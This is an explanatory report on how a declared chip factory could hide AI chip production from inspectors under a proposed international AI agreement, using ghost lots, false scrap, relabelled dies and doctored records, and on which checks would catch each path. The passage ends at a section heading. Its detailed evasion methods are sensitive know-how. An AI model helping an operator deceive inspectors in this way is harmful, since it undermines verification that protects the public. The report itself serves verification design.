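# How undeclared AI chips could be made inside a declared chip factory, and which checks would detect it

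## What a chip factory makes and what it would have to declare

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running large AI models. Researchers have proposed several international agreements that would cap how many of these chips the world makes, or track each one from the factory to a data center. Most of the proposals depend on factories reporting what they produce. A state that signed such an agreement but wanted more chips than the agreement allowed could try to build a secret factory, which would be very hard, or it could under-report the output of a factory that inspectors already visit. Under-reporting needs records that omit some of the product and a way to get that product out of the factory, but no new building or machines.

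A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. A declared fab is one whose existence, equipment and output its owner has reported under an agreement, and which inspectors may visit. The operator is the company running the fab, together with any state directing it. The verifier is the inspectorate or rival state that checks the operator's declarations. No such agreement is currently in force, and no international inspectorate counts chips at any fab.

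### From blank wafer to AI chip

Production begins with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon that the operator buys from a specialist supplier. Modern fabs use wafers 300 millimeters across. The entry of one blank wafer into production is called a wafer start, and large fabs have tens of thousands of wafer starts a month. Each finished wafer carries many copies of a chip, called dies. Hundreds of phone processors fit on a wafer. The main processor of an AI chip, the AI die, is often nearly as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure (about 26 by 33 millimeters), so only around sixty fit.

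A lot is a group of wafers, usually up to 25, that moves through the fab together in one carrier. The carrier is a sealed plastic box that vehicles on overhead rails take from machine to machine. Siemens, which sells factory software, puts the number of process steps along the way at more than 1,400.

Most of those steps belong to a repeating cycle. One machine lays a thin film over the wafer and another coats the film with a light-sensitive resist. A lithography machine then projects the pattern of one layer onto the resist, a developer washes part of the resist away, and an etching machine removes the film wherever the resist no longer covers it. Other machines implant impurities, clean the surface, polish it flat and measure the result. The wafer then goes through the cycle again for the next layer, and an advanced processor takes dozens of cycles.

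So each lot returns repeatedly to the same groups of machines, where it queues with lots from other products. A fab that makes phone processors and AI dies on the same process sends both through the same equipment, including the etching machines, in an order that scheduling software works out as it goes. Because the machines account for most of the cost of a fab, operators run them around the clock. For a verifier, a busy machine is therefore evidence that the fab is making something, but very weak evidence of what it is making.

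Cycle time is how long a lot takes to go from wafer start to finished wafer, including waiting and moving. It is about three months for an advanced processor, so a fab making them holds roughly three months' worth of starts, at every stage of completion. These are called wafers in process. Some become scrap, which means the fab withdraws them from production as damaged or defective. This can happen when a robot drops a wafer, a machine runs the wrong recipe, or a measurement is out of range and the damage can't be repaired. The fab also regularly runs non-product wafers, which it never intends to sell, through the same machines to test, monitor or warm up the equipment.

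A finished wafer goes to wafer test. A machine lowers a card of fine needles onto each die in turn, runs electrical tests and records the results in a wafer map, a grid showing which dies passed. Yield is the share of dies that pass, counting only finished wafers. It tends to start low on a new process and climb as engineers find the causes of failure. It is lower for large dies than for small ones, because a single defect spoils more silicon. After the test, a saw cuts the wafer into dies. Before a data center can use an AI die that passed, a packaging plant, often in another building or country, must mount it beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need and that only three companies make.

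### The software that knows where everything is

A fab moves tens of thousands of wafers through 1,400 steps, too many to direct by hand, so it relies on a manufacturing execution system (MES), the software that directs each lot and records what the machines did to it. When a carrier arrives at a machine, the MES checks that this is the next step on the lot's route and selects the recipe. It logs the lot, its wafers, the machine, the start and finish times and any measurements. It also records when a lot is put on hold, when an engineer splits a lot in two or merges it with another, and when a wafer is scrapped and why.

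Vendors of manufacturing execution systems (MES) describe very detailed records. Critical Manufacturing's *Semiconductor Manufacturing* advertises a system that enforces each lot's route, links each wafer to its lot and carrier, and tracks single wafers even between the chambers of one machine. Critical Manufacturing's *Advanced MES Capabilities for Semiconductor* (2024) describes an experiment inside a production lot, in which engineers split the wafers into groups, process each group differently, and merge them again at a defined point. Afterwards, the engineers have the full history of every wafer. Tech Briefs' *Advanced MES Capabilities for Semiconductor Front End Manufacturing* also lists data from sensors and operators.

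These sales documents describe what the software can do, which may be more than a given fab has switched on. Siemens is also selling a product, but its pitch is that tracking can fail. It describes a case in which a lot splits, the MES has a gap, and the lot can no longer be traced. A verifier who found such a gap could not assume that someone had made it on purpose.

Record-keeping gets harder after a wafer is sawn into many separate dies. According to Siemens' *Why traceability matters* (2026), a lot of 1,000 devices means 1,000 transactions at a single step. Siemens' *Semiconductor makers can't slow down for single device tracking* (2022) uses "tracing" to mean following a finished device back through the maps to its original place on the wafer. Many dies also carry an electronic chip ID, a permanent identifier that usually encodes lot, wafer and position. In *TSMC most definitely has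 a golden record of all AI chips*, Cankaya argues that TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, has kept an archive of what it produced.

Chipmakers keep these records because engineers need a wafer's history to find out why a batch failed, and because customers who buy chips for cars or servers insist on knowing it. An operator that cheated on an agreement would still need true records to run the fab, so it would probably keep them and show the verifier an edited version.

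### Why an agreement would count chips at the fab

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares the things an AI developer needs and finds computing hardware the easiest to control. Inspectors can count chips, but a state can hardly prove that it has kept no copy of a dataset, and controlling algorithms would mean controlling the people who know them.

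AI chips are easiest to count early in the supply chain. According to Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, lost or stolen AI chips have no notable physical signature and are hard to tell from other computers at a distance, but fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three of its plants support the process used to make most AI chips, according to the notes to the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). According to the same notes, however, China has an emerging domestic supply chain.

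Without a count at the source, many AI chips already can't be traced to an owner. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites the research group Epoch AI, which estimated the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and could trace 15.7 million of them to an owning company. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the rest could be traced with effort, leaving something like a million chips unaccounted for. Searching for data centers would find only the chips housed in large ones. Satellites reliably pick out a facility with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents (a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100, a chip with one large AI die), but a facility with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container and has no distinctive cooling equipment.

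If a wafer holds sixty dies and the yield is between 50 and 100 percent, 10,000 H100-sized dies require about 170 to 330 wafers, or seven to fourteen full lots. A large fab starts more than a thousand lots every month. The quantity that begins to be hard to find outside the factory is therefore a small fraction of one month's production, and a verifier would need a fairly exact count to catch it inside.

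How exact the declaration must be depends on the agreement. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring for any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, and on the same assumptions a single wafer yields more dies than that. But they calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to complete a training run at the draft's prohibited size. One missing wafer would therefore breach the agreement but pose little danger, while a dozen missing lots would pose a much greater one.

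### What the operator would declare

No fab has ever filed such a declaration, and the proposals give little detail about what one would look like. But the production sequence determines most of what it would have to contain, because a verifier needs a figure for each point where wafers or dies enter the account, leave it or change form.

| Entry | What the operator would report | Where the figure comes from |
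|---|---|---|
| Blank wafers | Deliveries and stock on hand | Receiving and stores records |
| Wafer starts | Blanks entering production, by product | MES, when it opens a lot |
| Wafers in process | Unfinished wafers, by product and stage | MES; inspectors could also count carriers |
| Non-product wafers | Test, monitor and warm-up wafers, including reuse | MES or separate equipment records |
| Scrap | Withdrawn wafers, with step and reason | MES |
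| Finished wafers | Wafers that have completed every step | MES, at the last step |
| Good and failed dies | Test results for each wafer | Wafer maps |
| Shipments | Wafers or dies leaving, with destination | Shipping records |

The entries have to agree with one another. For each product over any period:

*wafers in process at the start + wafer starts = finished wafers + scrap + wafers in process at the end*

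Take some invented numbers. A fab has 1,000 wafers of one product in process on the first of the month, starts 500 more, finishes 480 and scraps 10. It should have 1,010 in process on the last day, and inspectors who count 985 have found a lot's worth of wafers missing. A second sum covers the dies:

*finished wafers tested × dies per wafer = good dies + failed dies*

A third check compares the number of good dies with shipments and stock. Cycle time complicates these checks a little, because the wafers that finish in April mostly started in January. A verifier therefore cannot compare one month's starts with that month's output, and has to carry the unfinished wafers forward from one declaration to the next.

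Checking the sums can also require records from more than one company. Some fabs ship whole wafers and leave testing or cutting to another firm, so the verifier has to combine the fab's records with a count of good dies from a different site. Several of the entries are also commercial secrets. A rival could learn from starts by product who is ordering what, and from yield how well the process works. Harack and colleagues describe this problem in general terms: the openness that proves compliance also exposes things the other side has no need to know. An operator could reasonably ask to report totals instead of figures for each product, but this would make the declaration much less useful, because the verifier needs to know how many of the wafers carry AI dies.

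This kind of arithmetic catches an operator who alters one entry and forgets the others, but not one who leaves a wafer lot out of every entry, because the remaining figures still add up.

### What the proposals ask for

Scher and Thiergart give the fullest list of measures, assuming an adversary willing to spend billions of dollars on evading an agreement. Their fab inspections would use human inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits. The inspectors would check that a plant has the manufacturing capacity it claims and is not producing or distributing chips without authorization. Scher and Thiergart rate these inspections as highly feasible within a year. They also want a register of key production facilities and a chain of custody, in which firms document every transfer and period of storage along the supply chain. They say there are many ways to track production in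 practice and leave the details to future work.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, are less confident. They say a fab inspection could establish, for example, that the plant makes no more than a set number of chips, or that it makes only authorized designs. They grade the readiness of fab surveillance and inspection as medium, which in their scheme means that real-world use would take significant effort. The two ratings may not conflict. Putting inspectors and cameras in a fab requires no new technology, but someone still has to work out what to count and where to point the cameras.

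*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could use a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to put an upper bound on its output. They could also take sample chips partway through production to check that the design complies with the agreement. The bound would be useful against an operator who claims to run a small plant but has a large one. It is loose at a fab that makes several products, because every machine that could be printing AI dies could also be printing phone processors, and the bound covers both. The evasion the paper lists for fab inspections is hiding manufacturing capability. The paper does not discuss what an operator might do with capability it has declared.

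The draft treaty of November 2025 has the most formal provisions. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, and is designed for a hypothetical coalition led by the United States and China. Under Article VI, a technical body would coordinate the monitoring of chip production from fabrication through memory, testing, packaging and assembly, until each AI chip is in a declared facility. Production of AI chips would stop where monitoring is not feasible. The coalition's governing council could also cap annual output.

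Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors stand at the gates of former missile plants for thirteen years, weighing and sometimes x-raying vehicles large enough to carry a missile. They acknowledge that chips are harder to monitor because a chip's appearance reveals little about its function. They leave the monitoring methods to an annex that does not yet exist. Another article of the draft, on data centers, treats broken and defective AI chips as working ones until the technical body has certified their destruction. They do not specify whether that rule would also apply to scrapped wafers and dies that failed their tests in the fab. They also write that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

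Other work on chips and verification does not address how many chips a fab makes. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) on Yoshua Bengio's website proposes tamper-resistant hardware that would enforce rules on the chip itself, and it leaves fab detection and inspection out of scope. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines how to verify inside the fab that a chip contains what its design specifies and nothing else, and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. Even if a verifier could confirm this for every declared chip, they still would not know how many undeclared chips the same line had made.

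Koopmanschap and Barten compared the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six include some form of production tracking, but only three include fab inspections: Wasil and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart. The MIRI draft does not include inspections, although it requires monitoring and leaves the method open. Koopmanschap and Barten still think this part of the problem can be solved today. They expect no significant supply of chips to escape if every new AI chip is tracked from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation, transfers outside the regime are presumed forbidden, and any fab that cannot be tracked has to stop production.

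That judgment depends on the first number being right. Tracking chips from fabrication onward works only for chips entered in the account, and at a declared fab the operator makes the entries. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss theft in transport and covert fabs as ways chips might still escape the accounting, but they state that they assume the measures work as intended. Harack and colleagues come closer to the difficulty in a footnote, where they warn that secret production would make any accounting based on known chips misleading. They find some reassurance in the fact that the money and skilled people a country puts into known production are not available for secret production. That is little reassurance at a declared fab, where the same staff and machines could make both declared and undeclared chips.

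## How a diversion-path analysis is done

Nuclear inspectors have dealt for decades with plants that can make more than their operators report. The operator of a declared reactor, for example, can put extra uranium targets into the core, leave them until neutrons have turned some of the uranium into plutonium, and then remove them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, calls undeclared production at a declared plant "misuse" and uses this case to illustrate it. The closest equivalent in a fab is a ghost lot, which the machines process but the operator leaves out of the records it shows the verifier. Nothing goes missing from the declared stock in either case.

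The IAEA plans inspections using diversion-path analysis, in which analysts list every technically possible way of taking nuclear material out of a plant or using the plant for something undeclared. For whole countries, the IAEA uses a wider version, acquisition-path analysis, which also covers secret plants and imports and involves no judgement about whether the state intends to cheat. A path has to be complete. In one of the IAEA's examples, a state removes declared spent fuel, secretly reprocesses it at a declared plant, and turns the plutonium into metal at a hidden site. Inspectors have covered the path if they can block or detect any one of these steps. A diversion path at a fab likewise continues until the hidden dies have left the building and someone has packaged them, because a bare die can't run anything.

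For each path, the analyst works out what the operator would have to conceal, what physical trace would remain, and which check could detect that trace. In the reactor case, the operator has to falsify the record of what is in the core. But the operator also has to open the core to insert a target, so inspectors can seal the core and examine the seal on their next visit. If the seal is intact, they don't have to rely on the record.

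Most of the concealment methods in the IAEA's glossary have an obvious counterpart in a fab. A nuclear operator can overstate what it discarded (inflated scrap, in a fab) or understate what it received (ghost lots). It can borrow material from another plant during an inspection, as a fab might fill a gap with wafers from a sister site. It can substitute dummy fuel for real fuel, as a fab might load test wafers into a carrier meant for product. It can also delay inspectors at the door or tamper with their cameras.

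The IAEA grades traces of a forbidden activity as strong, medium or weak indicators, as Renda, Kim and colleagues describe in *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis*. A strong indicator is both necessary and sufficient for the activity, a medium one is necessary but not sufficient, and a weak one is neither. An AI wafer that appears in no record would come close to a strong indicator. Heavy use of the lithography machines is at best a medium one, since every wafer needs them, declared or hidden. Renda and colleagues also find that news reports, trade data and satellite images add little when the suspected activity is inside a declared plant. There, inspectors depend mostly on declarations they have verified on site, as they would in a fab.

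A list of paths does not tell inspectors where to spend their effort. Listner, Canty and colleagues, in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, rank the paths by grading each step from 0 (very attractive to the state) to 3 (very unattractive) on technical difficulty, time and cost. They keep the unattractive paths in the list, because a state may prefer a harder path if inspectors watch it less. For every check they then estimate the chance that it misses the activity, and multiply these chances along the path. Two checks that each miss 30 percent of the time would together miss 9 percent. The state's expected gain from a path is

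*value of success × chance of escaping detection − cost of being caught × chance of detection*

If honest behavior is worth zero and false alarms are ignored, a state whose penalty for being caught equals its gain from succeeding should stay honest once the chance of detection exceeds 50 percent. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the chance must exceed 90 percent. Listner and colleagues consider detection probabilities fairly easy to obtain for declared nuclear plants, but no one has measured them for fabs. Multiplying probabilities across checks also assumes that the checks fail independently, and two checks that both rely on the operator's manufacturing execution system (MES) would probably fail together.

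### How much, and how soon

Inspectors cannot look for every missing gram, so they need to define how large a loss matters and how quickly they must detect it. The standard safeguards agreement provides for "timely detection" of "significant quantities" but defines neither term. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) recounts that an advisory group of technical experts supplied provisional numbers in 1977. The IAEA now sets the significant quantity at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These are roughly the amounts from which the IAEA cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb, allowing for material lost in manufacturing.

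The time limit depends on how far the material is from being a weapon. The IAEA estimates that a prepared state needs seven to ten days to turn plutonium metal into bomb components, but one to three months if the plutonium is still in spent fuel. The detection goals that Cochran cites are one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. Cochran thinks these goals are badly chosen because a month is longer than the time needed to make the components, but too short for diplomacy to stop a state that inspectors have caught. Cochran also argues that the significant quantities should be about eight times smaller. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) states that the aim is credible assurance, because absolute assurance is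 impossible.

The IAEA also distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up over an accounting period. A fab operator could do either, by running a hundred hidden lots in one quarter or by adding a couple every week.

There is no agreed significant quantity for AI chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) assumes, for a rough calculation of inspection costs, that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a much stricter threshold of 16 H100s. At the rate they assume, 10,000 H100s would complete a training run of the prohibited size in little more than a day. Koopmanschap and Barten add that the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities may fall, so a quantity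 chosen today might soon be too large.

### Baker's three routes

Baker's appendix on chip accounts lists the ways a state could get AI chips to undeclared locations and gives checks for each. Baker intends it to show that checks with nuclear precedents could work, not as a policy proposal. Three of the routes involve making chips in secret.

| Route | Checks that Baker proposes |
|---|---|
| Under-reported output from declared machines | Instruments on the machines or their power supply; monitoring of the fab's purchases of materials; continuous monitoring of the perimeter and exits for undeclared chips |
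| Undeclared machines in a declared fab | Inspections that search for machines; comparison of the building with its declared design, to find secret rooms; monitoring of purchases of materials and machines; monitoring of the perimeter and exits for chips going out and machine parts coming in |
| Undeclared fabs | Satellites and other national intelligence; monitoring of suppliers' sales; challenge inspections, which are visits to a site that has aroused suspicion |

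For all of these, Baker would add interviews, tips from insiders, and inspections at short notice and random times.

A hidden fab or lithography machine is a large object that should not be there, so an inspector who finds one has found the violation. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that no covert fab could make frontier AI chips today, because such a plant is too big and complex to build unseen. They also point out that ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, which makes the machines easier to trace. When a declared fab under-reports its production, the only undeclared things in it are wafers that look like the ones beside them, and inspectors can recognize these wafers only by comparing measurements with the operator's declarations.

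Baker does not say what the instruments on the machines would count, or how they would distinguish AI wafers from phone processors on the same equipment. Two of Baker's three checks on under-reported output would also miss a wafer that the operator openly buys and starts, processes, and then falsely reports as scrap. The purchase records and machine counts would match the declaration, because the declaration was true up to that point. Only the watch on the exits could detect the false report. The same applies to a good die reported as a failure.

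Baker rates a group of measures, including the machine instruments, as apparently capable of at least 90 percent detection. That rating may be reasonable for wafers that never entered the records, but it is too optimistic for wafers that entered them and then dropped out. Baker's cost estimate assumes that inspectors can verify a fab's output without interrupting production, and Baker warns that costs could be much higher if they cannot.

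### The wafer balance

Nuclear accountants call the gap between their books and their stock "material unaccounted for". With a term for that gap, the sum for wafers reads:

*wafer starts = finished wafers + scrapped wafers + change in wafers in process + unexplained difference*

In the earlier example, where inspectors counted 985 wafers in process instead of 1,010, the unexplained difference is 25. If they had counted 1,035, the difference would be minus 25, and the fab would contain a lot of 25 wafers that the operator never recorded. The verifier can therefore use the sign to decide whether to look for missing wafers or unrecorded ones.

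For countable items, such as fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects a difference of zero, and any other result calls for an investigation, even if the cause turns out to be a clerical mistake. For bulk material, such as powders and solutions, it expects some difference, because no one can measure the contents of every tank and pipe exactly. Its expected measurement uncertainty is 1 percent at a plant that reprocesses plutonium and 25 percent at a separate waste store. Cochran calculates how much a state could hide within such margins. A pilot plant that reprocesses 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year handles about 800 kilograms of plutonium, and normal accounting differences of 0.5 to 1 percent come to 4 to 8 kilograms, or half to all of a significant quantity. At a plant ten times larger, a state could take enough plutonium for a bomb in about a month without detection.

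Wafers are items because each is a separate disc, usually with its own engraved mark, so a missing one is an anomaly however large the fab. Yield is more like bulk material. Inspectors can count the dies on a wafer, but the operator designs and runs the test that determines which are good. A verifier can estimate the expected yield from similar products, but the actual yield varies between lots and over time, and a small shortfall in good dies has many innocent explanations.

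The operator of a uranium enrichment plant could leave the same material out of every entry in its records, as with a ghost lot. According to the physicist Marvin Miller, whom Cochran quotes, inspectors as of 2005 could not detect an operator who understated the plant's capacity, fed in undeclared uranium after the monthly inspection and took out undeclared low-enriched product. To detect a similar omission at a fab, the verifier would need a figure independent of the operator's records, such as a physical count or a supplier's delivery record.

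### Four entries that can be false

The number of AI dies a fab should report is a product of five factors:

*good AI dies = wafer starts × share that are AI product × share not scrapped × dies per wafer × yield*

An operator who wants to report too few chips has to misstate at least one of the five entries. Dies per wafer is a poor choice because an inspector can check it by looking at a single wafer, which leaves four other entries to misstate.

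| False entry | What the operator does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Number of starts | Processes wafers it never reports, as ghost lots or in after-hours runs | Used blanks, machine time, extra carriers on the floor |
| Fate of a wafer | Finishes wafers that the records show as scrapped or lost in a split lot | Missing scrap, processing after the supposed end |
| Number of good dies | Reports good dies as failures | Working dies that should be dead |
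| Identity of the product | Reports AI wafers as something else | The AI pattern on the wafer itself |

An operator could also declare every die truthfully and then remove some from the storeroom. Checking the stock against the list of identifiers would reveal that they were missing.

Combined with a physical count, the wafer balance can expose wafers that were never recorded, or that are still moving through the fab after the operator wrote them off. But if the operator lies about the number of good dies or about the product, the balance shows no discrepancy, because every wafer is where the records put it.

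### The example fab

The paths are easier to compare if they all assume the same fab and the same hidden quantity. All the inputs in this table are assumptions and don't describe a real plant.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Wafer starts | 10,000 a month |
| AI product | Half of starts, 5,000 a month |
| Size of an AI die | 800 square millimeters |
| Candidate dies per AI wafer | About 63 |
| Yield | 60 percent |
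| Cycle time | Three months |

A 300-millimeter wafer holds 63 candidate dies of this size. Its area equals that of 88 dies, but rectangles don't fit neatly into a circle and the outermost ring of the wafer is unusable. At a 60 percent yield, an average wafer gives about 38 good dies, and a full lot of 25 wafers gives about 945. Ignoring scrap, the fab has 30,000 wafers in process at any time, in 1,200 carriers, and makes nearly 2.3 million good AI dies a year.

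Now suppose that the operator wants 100,000 undeclared AI chips a year, each with one die, which is the upper end of Baker's range:

*100,000 ÷ (63 × 0.6) ≈ 2,650 wafers*

That is 2.2 percent of the 120,000 wafers the fab starts in a year, or 4.4 percent of its AI wafers. Each month, the operator would have to divert about 220 wafers, or nine of the fab's 400 monthly lots. The operator would need only about 2,000 wafers a year if the yield were 80 percent, but 5,300 if each chip used two large dies, as many newer ones do. For Baker's lower figure of 10,000 chips, 265 wafers would be enough, or eleven lots in a year.

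Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 280,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2025, in breach of US export controls. The example fab's hidden output would be more than a third of that number. If each hidden chip were as powerful as an H100, their combined computing power would equal about a fifth of what Epoch AI estimates was smuggled that year.

Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the number of chips smuggled in 2025 runs from 110,000 to 751,000, so a verifier who watched only the black market could miss another 100,000 chips a year. The smuggling estimate also draws on records that hidden production would not leave. In one case that Epoch AI includes, press reports said that a Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but that Nvidia could find equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The allegation is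 unproven, but the gap of 50,000 came to light because someone had recorded the imports. A verifier looking for chips the fab never declared would have no such count to start from.

The verifier can base its inspection interval on the cycle time. Each hidden lot spends about three months on the floor, so a complete count every quarter would find each one in process, unless the operator could move it out for the day of the count. With one count a year, the operator could start hidden lots for nine months and finish them all before the inspectors returned. At a steady 100,000 chips a year, it takes about five weeks to start enough wafers for 10,000 chips and three more months to finish them. A quarterly count would come before the operator had that many dies, let alone packaged chips.

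The inspectors might not have to count everything. Baker gives a formula for the size of a random sample:

*items to examine = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)*

Here *p* is the chance of detection the inspectors want, *M* the number of irregular items and *N* the total number of items. Baker applies the formula to chips in data centers, where a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of 10,000 irregular chips among 2.5 billion takes about 580,000 examinations. In the example fab, about 660 hidden wafers would be in process at any time, or 2.2 percent of all wafers on the floor, so opening about 105 carriers at random would give a 90 percent chance of finding a hidden lot. The inspectors would have to choose from the carriers on the floor rather than from the operator's list, because a ghost lot would not be on the list.

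### The checks

The proposals by Baker and by Scher and Thiergart contain many of the checks below. The others follow from the four false entries.

| Check | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| Wafer purchases | Compares suppliers' deliveries of blank wafers with declared starts |
| Other supplies and power | Compares purchases of gases, chemicals and electricity with declared production |
| Physical inventory | Counts the wafers on the floor and compares them with the MES |
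| Records audit | Compares the MES with logs kept elsewhere, such as those of the machines |
| Machine instruments | Counts wafers at selected machines with its own sensors |
| Layout inspection | Compares rooms and machines with the declared floor plan |
| Scrap custody | Counts and identifies scrapped wafers and watches their destruction |
| Retesting | Tests a sample of dies that the operator reported as failures |
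| Product sampling | Compares the pattern on selected wafers with the declared design |
| Identifier matching | Looks for the electronic IDs of chips in use among the fab's declared dies |
| Packaging and memory accounts | Compares declared AI dies with what packaging plants receive and the memory they use |
| Portal monitoring | Checks everything that passes through the site's exits, around the clock |
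| Interviews and tips | Questions staff and protects whistleblowers |

### A state or a few insiders

How well a check works depends on whether the cheat is a state or a few employees. Cochran gives the example of nuclear reprocessing methods that leave the plutonium mixed with other radioactive elements. This makes the plutonium harder for an employee to steal, but a state could take the mixture to a small hidden laboratory and finish the separation within days.

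A few insiders at a fab would have to work against their own company. To run a ghost lot, they would need blank wafers, control of the MES, and machine time at more than a thousand steps over three months. Meanwhile, planners and process engineers with true records would be looking for the cause of every delay. The insiders would then need a packaging plant. It would be easier for them to steal finished wafers or dies, or to recover scrapped ones. The company would want to catch them, so its guards, cameras and stock records would be useful to the verifier.

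If the state directs the operator, the guards and database administrators work for the cheater. The operator can alter the MES, the scrap log and the shipping papers to agree, bring in wafers from another fab before a count, and delay inspectors at the cleanroom door by citing contamination or trade secrets. It can also blame thieves for any shortfall that inspectors discover. Baker notes that enforcement depends on knowing who committed a violation, and suggests strict security requirements throughout the supply chain to make discreet theft a less believable excuse.

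A state has more trouble with people and suppliers it does not control. Producing nine hidden lots a month would involve machine operators, engineers, testers and drivers, any of whom might talk. Foreign makers of blank wafers, chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory keep their own sales records, which the factory operator cannot edit. Supplier records are a weaker check where a state has domestic suppliers of all three, because it could direct them to falsify their records too.

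## Ghost lots and after-hours runs: wafers that never enter the records

A ghost lot is a batch of 25 wafers that the operator starts without reporting. It takes about three months to finish and runs on the same machines as the declared lots, because no fab keeps a spare production line. The operator of the example fab would start about nine ghost lots a month on top of the 400 it declares.

### Where the blanks come from

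Suppliers ship blank wafers in sealed boxes of 25, so 2,650 wafers a year is about two boxes a week. Two more boxes would attract no attention on a loading dock that already receives more than ninety a week. But a handful of companies, mostly in Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea, make most of the world's 300-millimeter wafers, and each has records of what it sold and to whom.

Of the purchases that Baker would monitor, blank wafers are the most useful. Each blank makes at most one finished wafer, so the operator cannot stretch the supply by changing a recipe. If suppliers report their deliveries directly to the verifier, 2,650 undeclared blanks would leave a 2 percent gap in the count, which is easy to see because blanks are counted as whole objects.

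The operator therefore needs blanks from somewhere else. It could buy them from a state-controlled domestic wafer maker, or borrow them from a sister fab, which would then have to overstate its own use. It could also stockpile blanks before the agreement begins. A year's supply is only 106 boxes, which would fit on a few pallets, so the verifier would have to count the blanks in every fab and warehouse on the first day. Or the operator could take blanks from declared deliveries and record them as non-product wafers. The purchases would then match, and the false entry would be in another part of the account.

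### Getting past the MES

To run a ghost lot, the operator has to bypass the manufacturing execution system (MES), edit its records or keep two sets of them.

Bypassing it means running the machines by hand. Engineers sometimes do this for repairs and experiments. They put a carrier on the machine, choose a recipe at its panel and start it. But with 1,400 steps per lot, 106 ghost lots a year would need about 148,000 manual starts, or roughly 400 a day, and one wrong recipe can ruin a lot. The wafers might also miss the automatic corrections that advanced processes rely on. ASML's *Strategic report* describes measuring machines that check how well each layer lines up with the one below and send the result to the lithography machine, which then adjusts its settings wafer by wafer. Without those adjustments, yield would fall. The people running the machines would also know that the carriers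 were missing from the system. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to be effective for checking claims about chip production. An operator might get a few lots a year through by hand, but nine a month seems implausible.

Deleting a ghost lot from the MES afterwards takes less work on the factory floor, because the MES can process the lot like any other. However, someone must also delete the lot from the machines' own logs, the transport system's record of carrier movements, and the measuring machines' stored results. The deletion also leaves unexplained gaps in the records of other lots, because a declared lot that waited two hours behind a ghost lot now seems to have waited for no reason. Until the deletion, an inspector who arrives unannounced can still find the true record.

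A state-directed operator would probably prefer to keep two sets of records. The fab runs on the true MES, and software generates a copy for the verifier that omits the ghost lots. Engineers keep the history they need, and nobody has to delete anything by hand. An audit of the copy alone would find nothing wrong, since a competent programmer can make it internally consistent.

The copy also has to match what inspectors can see on the floor, minute by minute. While a ghost lot is in an etching machine, the copy must show that machine as idle, under repair or busy with a declared lot. An inspector who sees a wafer enter a machine that is listed as idle has caught the operator, but this would rarely happen. In an illustrative case from FabTime (2009), a vendor of software for fab managers, lots spend 540 hours in the lithography area but only 80 in processing. If ghost lots divided their time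 in the same way throughout the fab, only about four of them would be in a machine at any moment. The rest would be waiting on shelves or riding on the overhead rails, so inspectors would have a better chance of finding ghost lots there.

### Twenty-six extra carriers

The 660 or so hidden wafers in process on any day would fill about 26 carriers. A ghost-lot operation cannot avoid this trace, but its size depends on how quickly the wafers are processed. ASML writes that turning a wafer into finished chips can take up to six months, which would double the number of carriers to about 53. An operator who sends ghost lots to the front of every queue might halve the original 26 to 13, but this would delay declared lots.

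Inspectors who count every carrier of product wafers should find about 1,226, while the records show 1,200. The carriers are spread across storage racks, machines, shelves under the rails and overhead vehicles, and they keep moving. If inspectors count one hall while the vehicles are running, the operator can send ghost lots into the hall they have just left. Baker considers the same trick in data centers, where staff might move hidden chips out of a room before inspectors reach it. Baker suggests that inspectors watch the exits and examine whatever leaves a room they have not yet searched. In a fab, inspectors would probably have to stop the transport system during the count. Ten inspectors would need about two hours, assuming one minute per carrier.

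Inspectors have to count wafers as well as carriers. Engineers often split lots, which leaves empty slots in the carriers. An operator could add five ghost wafers to a carrier that holds a declared lot of twenty, and the carrier count would still be correct. The loading stations on the machines already scan which slots are full, but the results go to the operator's software, so inspectors would want their own scanner.

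Surprise matters because 26 carriers are easy to hide. Each is a box about 40 centimeters across, and all 26 would fit in a small storeroom or a van. The operator could clear them from the floor with a day's warning, but doing it in an hour would be harder. Some lots would be inside machines, and others would be between steps that must follow each other within a few hours or the wafers spoil.

### Why the operator's list is the wrong place to start

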